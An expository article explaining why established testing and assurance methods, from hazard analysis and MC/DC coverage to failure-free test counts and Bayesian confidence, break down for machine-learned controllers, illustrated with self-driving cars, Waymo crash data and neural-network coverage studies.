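# Why established testing and assurance methods break down for machine-learned controllers

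## What established testing and assurance take for granted

A controller turns information about the world and a machine into commands to the machine. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. Autopilots and the software that steers and brakes a self-driving car are larger controllers. Engineers built the first automatic controllers from mechanical governors, later ones from analogue electronics, and then wrote them as programs on digital computers. Each time, somebody decided in advance what the device should do and wrote it down. A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts the controller until its outputs fit a large set of examples or until it scores well over many attempts at a task.

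Assurance means justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, quantify "rarely", for instance as no more than once in a million demands, and ask for reasons good enough that later experience will very probably confirm the claim. Testing supplies some of those reasons. Most of the rest come from people who have studied and understood the design, which is hard to do with learned controllers.

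Many controllers work in a closed loop, where their commands change the situation they have to deal with next. In a simplified self-driving car, a learned vision component turns camera images into a list of nearby objects and their positions, a planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a braking system carries out the planner's commands to slow down. If the car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, about 13 metres a second, towards a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing, and the vision component reports the bus half a second late, the car is nearly 7 metres closer when the planner reacts. The car then has to brake harder, and every later camera image differs from the one the camera would have taken after a timely report. A tester who plays recorded video to the vision component won't see these effects, because the bus in the recording approaches at the speed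 the original driver chose.

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off children, since the children may be crossing the road in front of it. A self-driving car must stop too, and its makers have to convince others that it will.

### From hazard analysis to assurance case

Makers of aircraft, railways, reactors and medical devices follow broadly the same sequence of work, starting with the harm a system could cause. Each industry has standards for the details. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate, so a safe system can still carry some risk.

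Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. Driving past the stopped bus is a hazard every time it happens, even when no child steps out. Analysts look for hazards in two directions, neither of which guarantees a complete list. *Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, describes both. Working forwards, analysts start from a possible mistake in one component and ask where it could lead. One established method for this is HAZOP, in which they ask what would happen if each output of a design were late, wrong or absent. The vision component might report the bus too late, report it as a parked lorry, or not report it at all. Working backwards, they start from the hazard and collect its possible causes, such as worn brakes or a planner that treats the bus as an obstacle to drive around.

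Designers then try to remove each hazard or, if they can't, to make it less likely or less harmful. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who cannot remove everything that burns or sparks can add a system that puts fires out. That system can also fail, so they include it in the next round of hazard analysis. After several rounds, the team has a set of requirements, which state what the system must or must not do. Requirements describe changes in the world and leave open how the machine brings them about. In the bus example, one requirement might be that the car must stop before it reaches a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off.

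A specification turns this into requirements for the components. Suppose the car brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared. From 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), it needs 13.4² / (2 × 3), or about 30 metres, to stop, and half a second of processing adds another 7. The specification for the vision component could then be to report every such bus from at least 40 metres away. These figures are illustrative, and they assume the road has enough grip for that braking. On ice that allows braking at just 1 metre per second squared, the same car needs about 97 metres, so a vision component that meets its 40-metre specification will not prevent the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about the environment to be often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole undertaking. Engineers therefore state the conditions in which the system should work, called its operational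 design domain. A crude example is "dry roads, up to 30 miles an hour".

Programmers write code to a specification, and testers check the code against it. Engineers usually draw the whole process as a letter V. Down the left side, requirements become specifications for subsystems and then for components. Code sits at the bottom. Up the right side, testers check single components, then assembled subsystems, then the whole vehicle, each against the document at the same height on the left. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, value the V because it pairs each type of test with a design or requirement document, and they contrast it with testing that only looks for bugs.

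The links between the documents are as important as the documents. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that civil aircraft engineers have to show how the result of each refinement step traces back to the original requirements and safety analyses. For the car, a tester should be able to trace a test (bus at 45 metres, dusk, lights flashing) to the sentence in the requirements that it checks and to the code that makes the car stop. That sentence also serves as the test oracle, which is the testers' term for whatever decides whether the car passed. Testers also measure coverage, here the share of the code that the tests have exercised, and any code that no requirement-based test reaches needs an explanation.

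Finally, the team writes an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument supports a main claim, such as "the car does not pass stopped school buses in its operational design domain". This claim rests on smaller claims, which are supported by test results, analyses, measurements and records of how the team worked.

Counting failures in tests is not enough to show that a system is as safe as society expects aircraft to be. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this would take an infeasibly large number of tests, so engineers also examine the design until they have good grounds to believe that it contains few faults or none. At a trade conference in June 2026, Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for many years, complained of "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone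 is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In December 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored a workshop to reduce the many objectives in aviation standards to a small set. Its participants and their successors arrived at three properties, which Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway stress that only the wording of these ideas is new, and they find the same ideas in the standards for cars. The three properties therefore conveniently summarize what established assurance has to show. Each depends on something that engineers could take for granted as long as people wrote the code.

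Intent means that the specification correctly and completely captures the requirements. (Holloway applies the term slightly earlier, to whether the written record captures what stakeholders want.) *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case of failed intent at a chemical reactor, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described some forty years ago. The requirement was that after a fault the computer should "leave all controlled variables as they were". The system engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean the values their software set, such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. The code did what the programmers thought the requirement meant, so no test based on their reading would have caught the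 error.

Showing intent requires writing down the desired behaviour precisely enough to compare it with the requirement. Goodloe calls the result an actionable specification. It usually has two conditions, one on the starting state (ψ) and one on the result (φ). The system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. The specification also defines wrong behaviour as any run that starts with ψ true and does not end with φ true, and testers need this definition for their oracle.

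An implementation is correct if it does what its specification demands under all the operating conditions, normal and abnormal, that the developers can foresee. Established methods for checking this rest on the assumption that the text of a program governs what the program does. Lennon and Ashmore (2017) spell out this assumption in *Progress Towards the Assurance of Non-Traditional Software*. In the traditional process, engineers refine system requirements step by step into source code, and they judge the completeness of their tests largely by how much of that code the tests cover. Code coverage is a sensible measure only if the structure of the code determines the behaviour. This is true of a hand-written planner, where a reviewer can find the branch that handles stopped buses, read its condition and check that a test has taken it.

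Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the specification does no unacceptable harm. Finished software nearly always contains such parts. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions installs the whole library. Manufacturers also reuse older components when they need only part of them. Engineers rely on being able to find the extra code. If they can trace every required function to the code that implements it, any code left over is extra, and they can inspect it, disable it or isolate it from the parts that matter.

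A product can have one of these properties and lack another. The reactor's program arguably had correctness but not intent. A program with perfect documentation of both might still contain a forgotten test mode that releases the brakes.

### What training puts in place of the specification

Developers train controllers and their components in several ways. In supervised learning, they pair each input with the right answer, such as an image with the label "school bus", and the training procedure adjusts the neural network's weights (its internal numbers, often many millions of them) until its outputs match the labels. Imitation learning applies this to actions. The examples record what a skilled driver did in each situation, and training adjusts the network to act more like the driver. In reinforcement learning, developers write a reward, a formula that scores outcomes, instead of supplying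 right answers. The controller improves by trial and error, in a simulator or in the real world, as training makes actions that led to high scores more likely.

Supervised learning is the natural choice for the car's vision component. The planner could be trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, or written by hand. The learned parts have no written specification, so training data or a reward function defines the intended behaviour instead.

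For supervised learning, the National Academies state that the set of training examples is the specification, and that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of sensor inputs. Between the examples, developers have to hope that similar inputs will produce suitably similar outputs. Koopman and Wagner likewise note that the requirements and high-level design of autonomous vehicles are only implicit in the training data. A person can easily write "school bus with its red lights flashing" in a requirement, but it is much harder to express that as a condition on the millions of pixel values in a camera image. Goodloe asks how one would specify a hummingbird for a program that sorts photographs of birds, and knows of no general answer. *RBT4DNN* (2025), which concerns testing neural networks against requirements, identifies such sensor data as an obstacle to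 formal specifications in critical systems where every test must trace back to a requirement.

Recordings of human drivers contain the school-bus rule only as scattered examples, along with any cases in which a driver broke it. A reward formula expresses the rule as a penalty. If the formula adds points for progress and subtracts points for passing a stopped bus, it does not forbid passing the bus, and the trained planner's behavior depends on the size of the penalty and how often buses appeared in training. Intent becomes hard to show in all of these cases because there is no written statement to compare with the requirement.

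Correctness is hard to establish because, as Lennon and Ashmore point out, developers can train one general-purpose neural-network program for jobs that have nothing in common. A reviewer could read every line of code in the car's vision component without learning whether it recognises buses, or even whether it was built for roads. Testers can hold back some of the examples during training and measure how often the network gets them right. This is useful evidence, but Goodloe considers it a statistical argument at best, because nothing defines precisely how the network should respond to inputs unlike those it has already received.

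As for innocuity, the National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as key evidence for a bear. No one had asked the system to detect snow. It learned to do so from the photographs, and there is no line of code that an engineer could delete to remove this behavior. Collins Aerospace (2023) explains what this means for certification. Neither the weights of a network nor the lines of code that run it represent design choices traceable to a requirement, so engineers cannot find unrequired behavior by looking for parts that don't trace to one.

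Some learned components can still be specified. Goodloe notes that engineers know how to build collision-avoidance systems for aircraft by conventional means, so they can write an actionable specification for a network trained to do that job and check the network against it. Perception is the hard case because there is no effective conventional solution to take a specification from. The three properties also don't always fail together. Daw and Holloway cite a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully show intent or correctness because they had doubts about how representative the data were, but they did establish innocuity. A battery monitor can presumably do harm in fewer ways than a component that a car's brakes depend on.

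Specialists disagree about how much of the old process survives. Koopman, in Shaw's summary, argues that machine learning breaks the V model because the model needs rigour and machine learning is probabilistic. The National Academies propose rebuilding the process. Developers would divide the operational design domain into a catalogue of scenarios, state how much training data the learned component needs for each and how varied it must be, and have a separate team collect the data for checking. The two views are closer than they appear, because the National Academies concede that the rebuilt process rests on assumptions nobody can check before the system is in use, above all that the training data vary in every way that will matter on the road.

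### Two difficulties for the tester

The vision component, the planner and the brakes form a composed system, in which several components, at least one of them learned, feed their outputs to one another. Safety is a property of the whole system. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that uncertainty and meaning can get lost at every boundary as information passes from sensors through perception and planning to physical action, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the assembled system behaves correctly.

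There is no precise bound on how much testing a system built from several components needs. For a car with a vision component, a planner and brakes, no accepted calculation gives the number of tests after which the whole car has been tested enough and testers can stop.

The other difficulty is handling known hazards. A team that has identified the stopped school bus as a hazard can add a rule for it to a hand-written planner and test that rule. With a learned controller, the team can add examples or change the reward and retrain, but it can't identify a line of code that handles the hazard, and there is no guarantee that the retrained car will stop for the next bus.

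## Setting the target: how many failure-free tests a safety claim needs

Testers can check a safety claim only if it includes a number. "The car stops for school buses" could mean that it always stops, which no finite set of tests can show. Suppose the makers claim instead that the car fails to stop for at most one bus in a thousand. If it stops for every bus in testing, how many buses must the tests include before anyone should believe the claim?

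### From a failure rate to a number of tests

If the car fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails once in a thousand tests on average would pass 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 clean tests are very weak evidence that a car fails less often than that. The same car would pass 3,000 in a row just under 5% of the time, and by convention testers accept the claim at that point. They call this 95% confidence, meaning that a car no better than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

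The general rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for n, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, so the smallest n is about 3/p.

If the car fails once, the testers need the probability of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to be 0.05 or less. That takes about 4.7/p tests, so one missed bus raises 3,000 tests to roughly 4,700. Two failures raise the number to 6.3/p and three to 7.8/p. The testers should choose their plan beforehand. If they plan 3,000 tests but extend the run to 4,700 after seeing one failure, a car exactly at the limit has a total chance of 7% to 8% of passing at one stage or the other, so they no longer have 95% confidence. Engineers usually respond to a failure by changing the car, and then they also have to decide how much of the earlier test record still counts.

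| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free tests, at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 340 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 3,400 years |
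| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 470 million | 34,000 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 340,000 years |

Running a thousand copies at once divides the times by a thousand, which still leaves 340 years for the last row.

### Why nobody tests their way to one in a billion

The last row applies to airliners. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one such failure in a billion hours.

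Nobody has settled the target for cars. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and the rate of fatal accidents is a little over 10 per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a mere tenfold improvement. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that cutting Germany's 3,200 or so annual road deaths to a tenth would still mean driverless cars killing 320 people a year, which he called a disaster. They find an improvement of 100 or even 1,000 times plausible as a target, which would be at least as demanding as the one for aircraft.

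Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish such rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examines the usual ways of reducing the testing needed. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures, but extrapolating that far still takes an impractical amount of testing. Another is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If three programs each fail once in a thousand runs and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion runs. Butler and Finelli objected that separately written programs may well fail on the same difficult inputs, and that confirming independence at this level would require the same tests the teams had hoped to avoid.

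*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, examines how well a failure-free test predicts future operation without failure. The calculation starts with an observer who considers every value of the failure rate λ equally likely. After n hours without a failure, the observer weights each value of λ in proportion to e^(−λn), so high rates become implausible. Averaging over λ with these weights gives a probability of n / (n + t) that the next t hours will also pass without failure. This is one half when t = n, so a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years of running, would give an even chance of getting through the next billion without failure. For a 95% chance, the test would have to last 19 times as long as the period being predicted.

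In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated this for cars. The American rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and 3/p is 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years to show only that they are no worse than the average for human drivers. Showing a rate of one death per billion miles would take 3 billion miles without a death, and showing a rate one-hundredth that of human drivers would take about 30 billion.

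### How conventional software escapes

Airliners have a good safety record, although nobody tested their software for 340,000 years. The calculations above assume an observer who knows only a system's test record, whereas aircraft engineers also know its design.

Bloomfield and Rushby express this knowledge as a degree of confidence. If engineers are 95% confident that the traditional process has worked, they see a 5% chance that the system contains any faults. A system with no faults will not fail, however long it runs, so the tests only have to address the 5% chance that faults exist.

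The method for combining the two is conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose that a faulty version of the system would survive n hours of testing with probability r. It would then survive 11n hours with probability r¹¹. Once the real system has come through n hours without failing, the probability that it will also come through the next 10n is

(0.95 + 0.05r¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05r).

Nobody knows r, so the analyst uses the value that gives the worst answer, which is why the method is called conservative. That value is about 0.78, and even then the probability of another 10n failure-free hours is 96%. For the observer with no opinion, it is n / (n + 10n), or 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with prior confidence of this kind, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely.

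The engineers' confidence alone would have given 95% before anyone ran a test, so the tests account for about one percentage point of the 96% over this long horizon. They contribute more over shorter periods, and for the next n hours the guaranteed figure is nearly 99%.

An approach called bootstrapping makes the testing practical. A fleet may need to fly a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft that enter service in the first year might fly only 100,000 between them. By the tenfold rule, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to support that year. Ten copies of the system could complete that in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and so on as the fleet grows.

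Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. He also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that later experience only lowers the estimate further. Their reply is reasonable as long as the starting confidence is justified.

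Bootstrapping also requires a way to handle failures in service. Commercial aircraft must be designed to prevent any single fault from causing a catastrophe, so the first sign of trouble should be a lesser incident. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the regulator can order a repair or ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

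### What a learned controller loses

All of this depends on the 95% figure. It may be optimistic for a hand-written planner, but reviewers who have read the code have some grounds for it, whereas they have no such grounds for a trained network.

For perception, test results already show that faults exist. A vision network that labels 99% of the held-back images correctly mislabels one in a hundred. Some of those errors may do no harm, because another image follows a fraction of a second later, but nobody who has seen that score can be 95% confident that the network contains no faults.

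Under the formula, lowering the confidence that the system is free of faults from 95% to 50% cuts the guaranteed chance of getting through the next 10n hours without a failure from 96% to about 60%. At 10% confidence, the chance falls to 16%. With no confidence, the method guarantees nothing, and even the more generous observer with no opinion is back to giving a 9% chance. These figures quantify Koopman's criticism of bootstrapping. A company that expands tenfold on the strength of a clean record alone should expect a failure before it has finished the expansion.

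Some prior knowledge may be recoverable, because it can take weaker forms than a belief in perfection. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) aims to bound the probability that a network misclassifies an input drawn at random from real use. Earlier work from the same group had shown how to use knowledge about components to estimate a whole system's reliability, but had left open where that knowledge would come from. The 2021 paper combines data on how often each kind of input occurs with evidence on whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the input. This gives a useful estimate of a failure rate above zero, but it does not justify the tenfold multiplier. Another response is to seek prior confidence in a simple engineered guard that people can still understand, rather than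 in the network.

### The record of Waymo's cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its software relies heavily on learned components. Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, provides an independent answer for part of the mileage. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding freeways. Crash counts were hard to compare because companies had to report nearly any physical contact to the federal regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers read the reports of 736 incidents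 involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which biases the comparison against the automated cars.

That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

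| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, since at the human rate the cars would have had about 203 crashes. Coding the reports involved judgement, but studies using other methods, including insurance claims, found a difference in the same direction. The figures for single cities are less reliable. Austin's rate is based on two crashes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 0.52 injury crashes per million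 miles there, against 3.25 for human drivers. The San Francisco comparison is slightly mismatched because the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas where the cars did not operate.

Crash rates are easy to establish because crashes are common, but deaths are much rarer. No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the study period, but few such crashes would be expected even at the human rate. Human-driven vehicles in the comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because a crash between two vehicles counts once for each of them.) At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

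Since then, at least three fatal crashes have involved Waymo cars. The earliest was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver.) In September 2025, also in Tempe, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

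Two of the three fall within the 271.3 million miles. Under the rule for two failures, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate of involvement is below 2.2 per 100 million miles, so the record falls just short. The Dallas crash raises the requirement to about 352 million. These estimates are rough because they apply an older human rate from four areas to a fleet that has since spread, and any fatal crash missing from the count would raise the requirement again. They also ignore blame, which in Tempe and Dallas seems to lie mainly with other drivers. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference. It does report 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of an expected 58. That is strong evidence about severe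 crashes as a group, but it does not establish the rate of deaths.

The 271 million miles also combine all of Waymo's software releases, because dividing the miles between them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is sensible for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but the 3/p rule applies to one system with one fixed p, and a new release starts with no miles of its own. To decide whether to put a release on the road, Waymo relies on a separate safety framework and an assurance case.

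New places raise a similar problem. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, in cities that get little snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated, or to other companies. For other companies, nobody can even calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 comparable driverless crashes but no published mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data collection system is too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

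### What any count of tests takes for granted

Even a claim of one failure in a thousand, which needs only 3,000 failure-free tests, is harder to support than it looks. The conditions Bloomfield and Rushby list include drawing the tests at random from the operational profile, which states how often each kind of situation arises in real use. Driving around at random does not achieve this. A fleet that works mostly at night could cover a million miles and meet hardly any school buses, so its clean record would be little evidence of how it handles them. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of those involving human drivers, which may reflect such a mismatch. Without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether the cars are worse at night or drive more at night. Testers can run extra tests of rare situations in simulation and correct for the imbalance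 afterwards, but the correction also requires the operational profile.

The test oracle must be right too. If it catches only half of the failures, a clean record of 3/p tests supports a failure rate of 2p, not p. On the road, it can be hard to say what counts as a failure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. Most were clearly other drivers' mistakes, and 48 began with someone hitting the Waymo from behind. The review describes an October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, where a Waymo that was not approved for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. Waymo reasonably leaves such crashes out of its comparison with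 human drivers, because police data on human drivers leave them out too. But an oracle that looks only for contact with the Waymo will always miss this kind of failure.

The statistical argument also assumes that the future will resemble the past. A program may slowly fill its memory and fail only after weeks of running, or an attacker may find a way in that nobody tried during the tests. Roads and traffic also change. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ruling out such effects takes analysis of the software, the other components and the test equipment, so even a purely statistical argument needs some understanding of the design.

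The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also holds only if the tests are independent, and tests of cars in the same fleet may not be. If the cars depend on a shared service, an hour in which a thousand of them drive safely is closer to one test of that service than to a thousand. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across the city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, apparently because the whole service had shut down at once. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Two months earlier, Apollo Go had announced more than 118 million driverless miles.

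## Testing the learned component on its own

The 3/p rule needs only a random sample of situations and a count of failures. Testers of hand-written software can improve on random testing by reading the program and choosing tests that suit it, and a few well-chosen tests may replace thousands of random ones. The car's vision network, tested apart from the planner and the brakes, gives testers much less information for choosing tests.

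### Why one test can stand for many

Suppose a programmer writes the planner's rule for school buses by hand:

```
if bus and lights and distance <= 40:
    brake()
else:
    keep_speed()
```

The program receives two yes-or-no inputs (is there a bus, are its lights flashing) and a distance in metres. If the sensor measures up to 200 metres in steps of 10 centimetres, there are 2,001 × 4 = 8,004 possible inputs. The program makes the same comparisons and runs the same line of code at 20 metres as at 25, so a car that brakes correctly at 20 will also do so at 25. Testers call a group of inputs that the program handles in the same way an equivalence class. Either all the inputs in a class fail or none does, so one test per class is enough.

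Mistakes tend to occur at the edges of the classes. If the programmer typed `<` instead of `<=`, tests at 20 and 100 metres would pass, but the car would ignore a bus at exactly 40 metres. Testers therefore add boundary values, here 40.0 and 40.1 metres.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the program the tests have reached. The simplest version counts lines. Two tests, one that makes the car brake and one that doesn't, execute every line of this program but can miss a serious error. Suppose the programmer wrote `bus and (lights or distance <= 40)`. Both tests could pass, because the car would still brake for a nearby bus with flashing lights and keep its speed on an empty road. But it would also brake for a nearby parked bus with its lights off.

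For the most critical aircraft software, the aviation standard DO-178C demands a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests achieve this for the bus rule:

| Bus ahead | Lights flashing | Within 40 metres | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | brake |
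| no | yes | yes | keep speed |
| yes | no | yes | keep speed |
| yes | yes | no | keep speed |

Each lower row differs from the top row in one condition. The row with the lights off exposes the misplaced `or`. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. If the programmer forgot about icy roads, the program has no code for ice, and tests can cover every line without revealing the omission. But testers can use coverage to find lines they haven't tested, and it has a clear endpoint at 100%.

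### Why a neural network has no such classes

A typical network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called ReLU. Every image goes through the same multiplications, whether it shows a school bus or an empty road, so the same lines of code run each time.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues measured line coverage for fifteen neural networks, three for each of five tasks that included steering a car and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of code in each network, so by the standards of ordinary software, line-coverage testing of a steering network would be complete after ten images.

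Executing the lines of a learned component's code reveals very little because, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, data, rather than instructions, essentially determine what the component does.

The function max(0, z) can be seen as a kind of branch, since each neuron is either on (z above zero) or off. For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula that applies to every input sharing the pattern. But a small network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The patterns also mean nothing to a tester. A programmer wrote the branch for flashing lights so that the car would treat them differently, whereas a neuron switches on at a particular value because training happened to leave its weights there.

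The strongest evidence against equivalence classes comes from adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs changed too little for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated them for image classifiers, as Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) recount in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*. Anyone with access to the network's weights can easily produce such images. The usual method calculates how each pixel value affects the network's error, nudges every value in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this while keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

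Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because they add up across many values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a neuron's weights have an average size of 0.1 and someone changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If all the changes push the neuron's sum in the same direction, they shift it by 3,072 × 0.1 / 255, or about 1.2. That can easily be enough to turn the neuron on or off, and later layers may amplify the effect.

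The annual competition for tools that analyse neural networks includes three networks trained to recognise German road signs, two of which label more than 95% of test images correctly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for nine images, each tested with five limits on how far the pixel values may change. In 36 of the 45 cases (80%), the best tool found an altered image that the network got wrong. No tool could show that any of the other nine cases was safe. The sample is tiny and these networks use a compressed format with two-valued weights, so the 80% rate is weak evidence about other networks. The results do show that a network that labels one picture of a sign correctly may mislabel a nearly identical one.

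Most adversarial examples, such as camera images altered pixel by pixel, are unrealistic, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. But they still matter for testing, the paper explains, because ordinary coverage assumes that inputs exercising the same part of the code all fail or all pass. Adversarial examples break that assumption, so a passed test is evidence only about the image tested.

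### The attempt to count neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* proposed replacing line coverage with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test, after rescaling each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1. The ten inputs that executed every line activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the networks, and only 2.5% to 3.9% in the steering networks.

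Many variants followed. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others imitate MC/DC. One of these, sign-sign coverage, checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer (*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, 2020). *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that calculates six of these measures and reports results from trying it on networks including one for taxiing aircraft.

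*DeepXplore*'s own results were an early sign that full neuron coverage does not mean enough testing. Starting from 12 images, its test generator activated every neuron outside the final, fully connected layers of a steering network in about 12 seconds, which is too little testing for a car.

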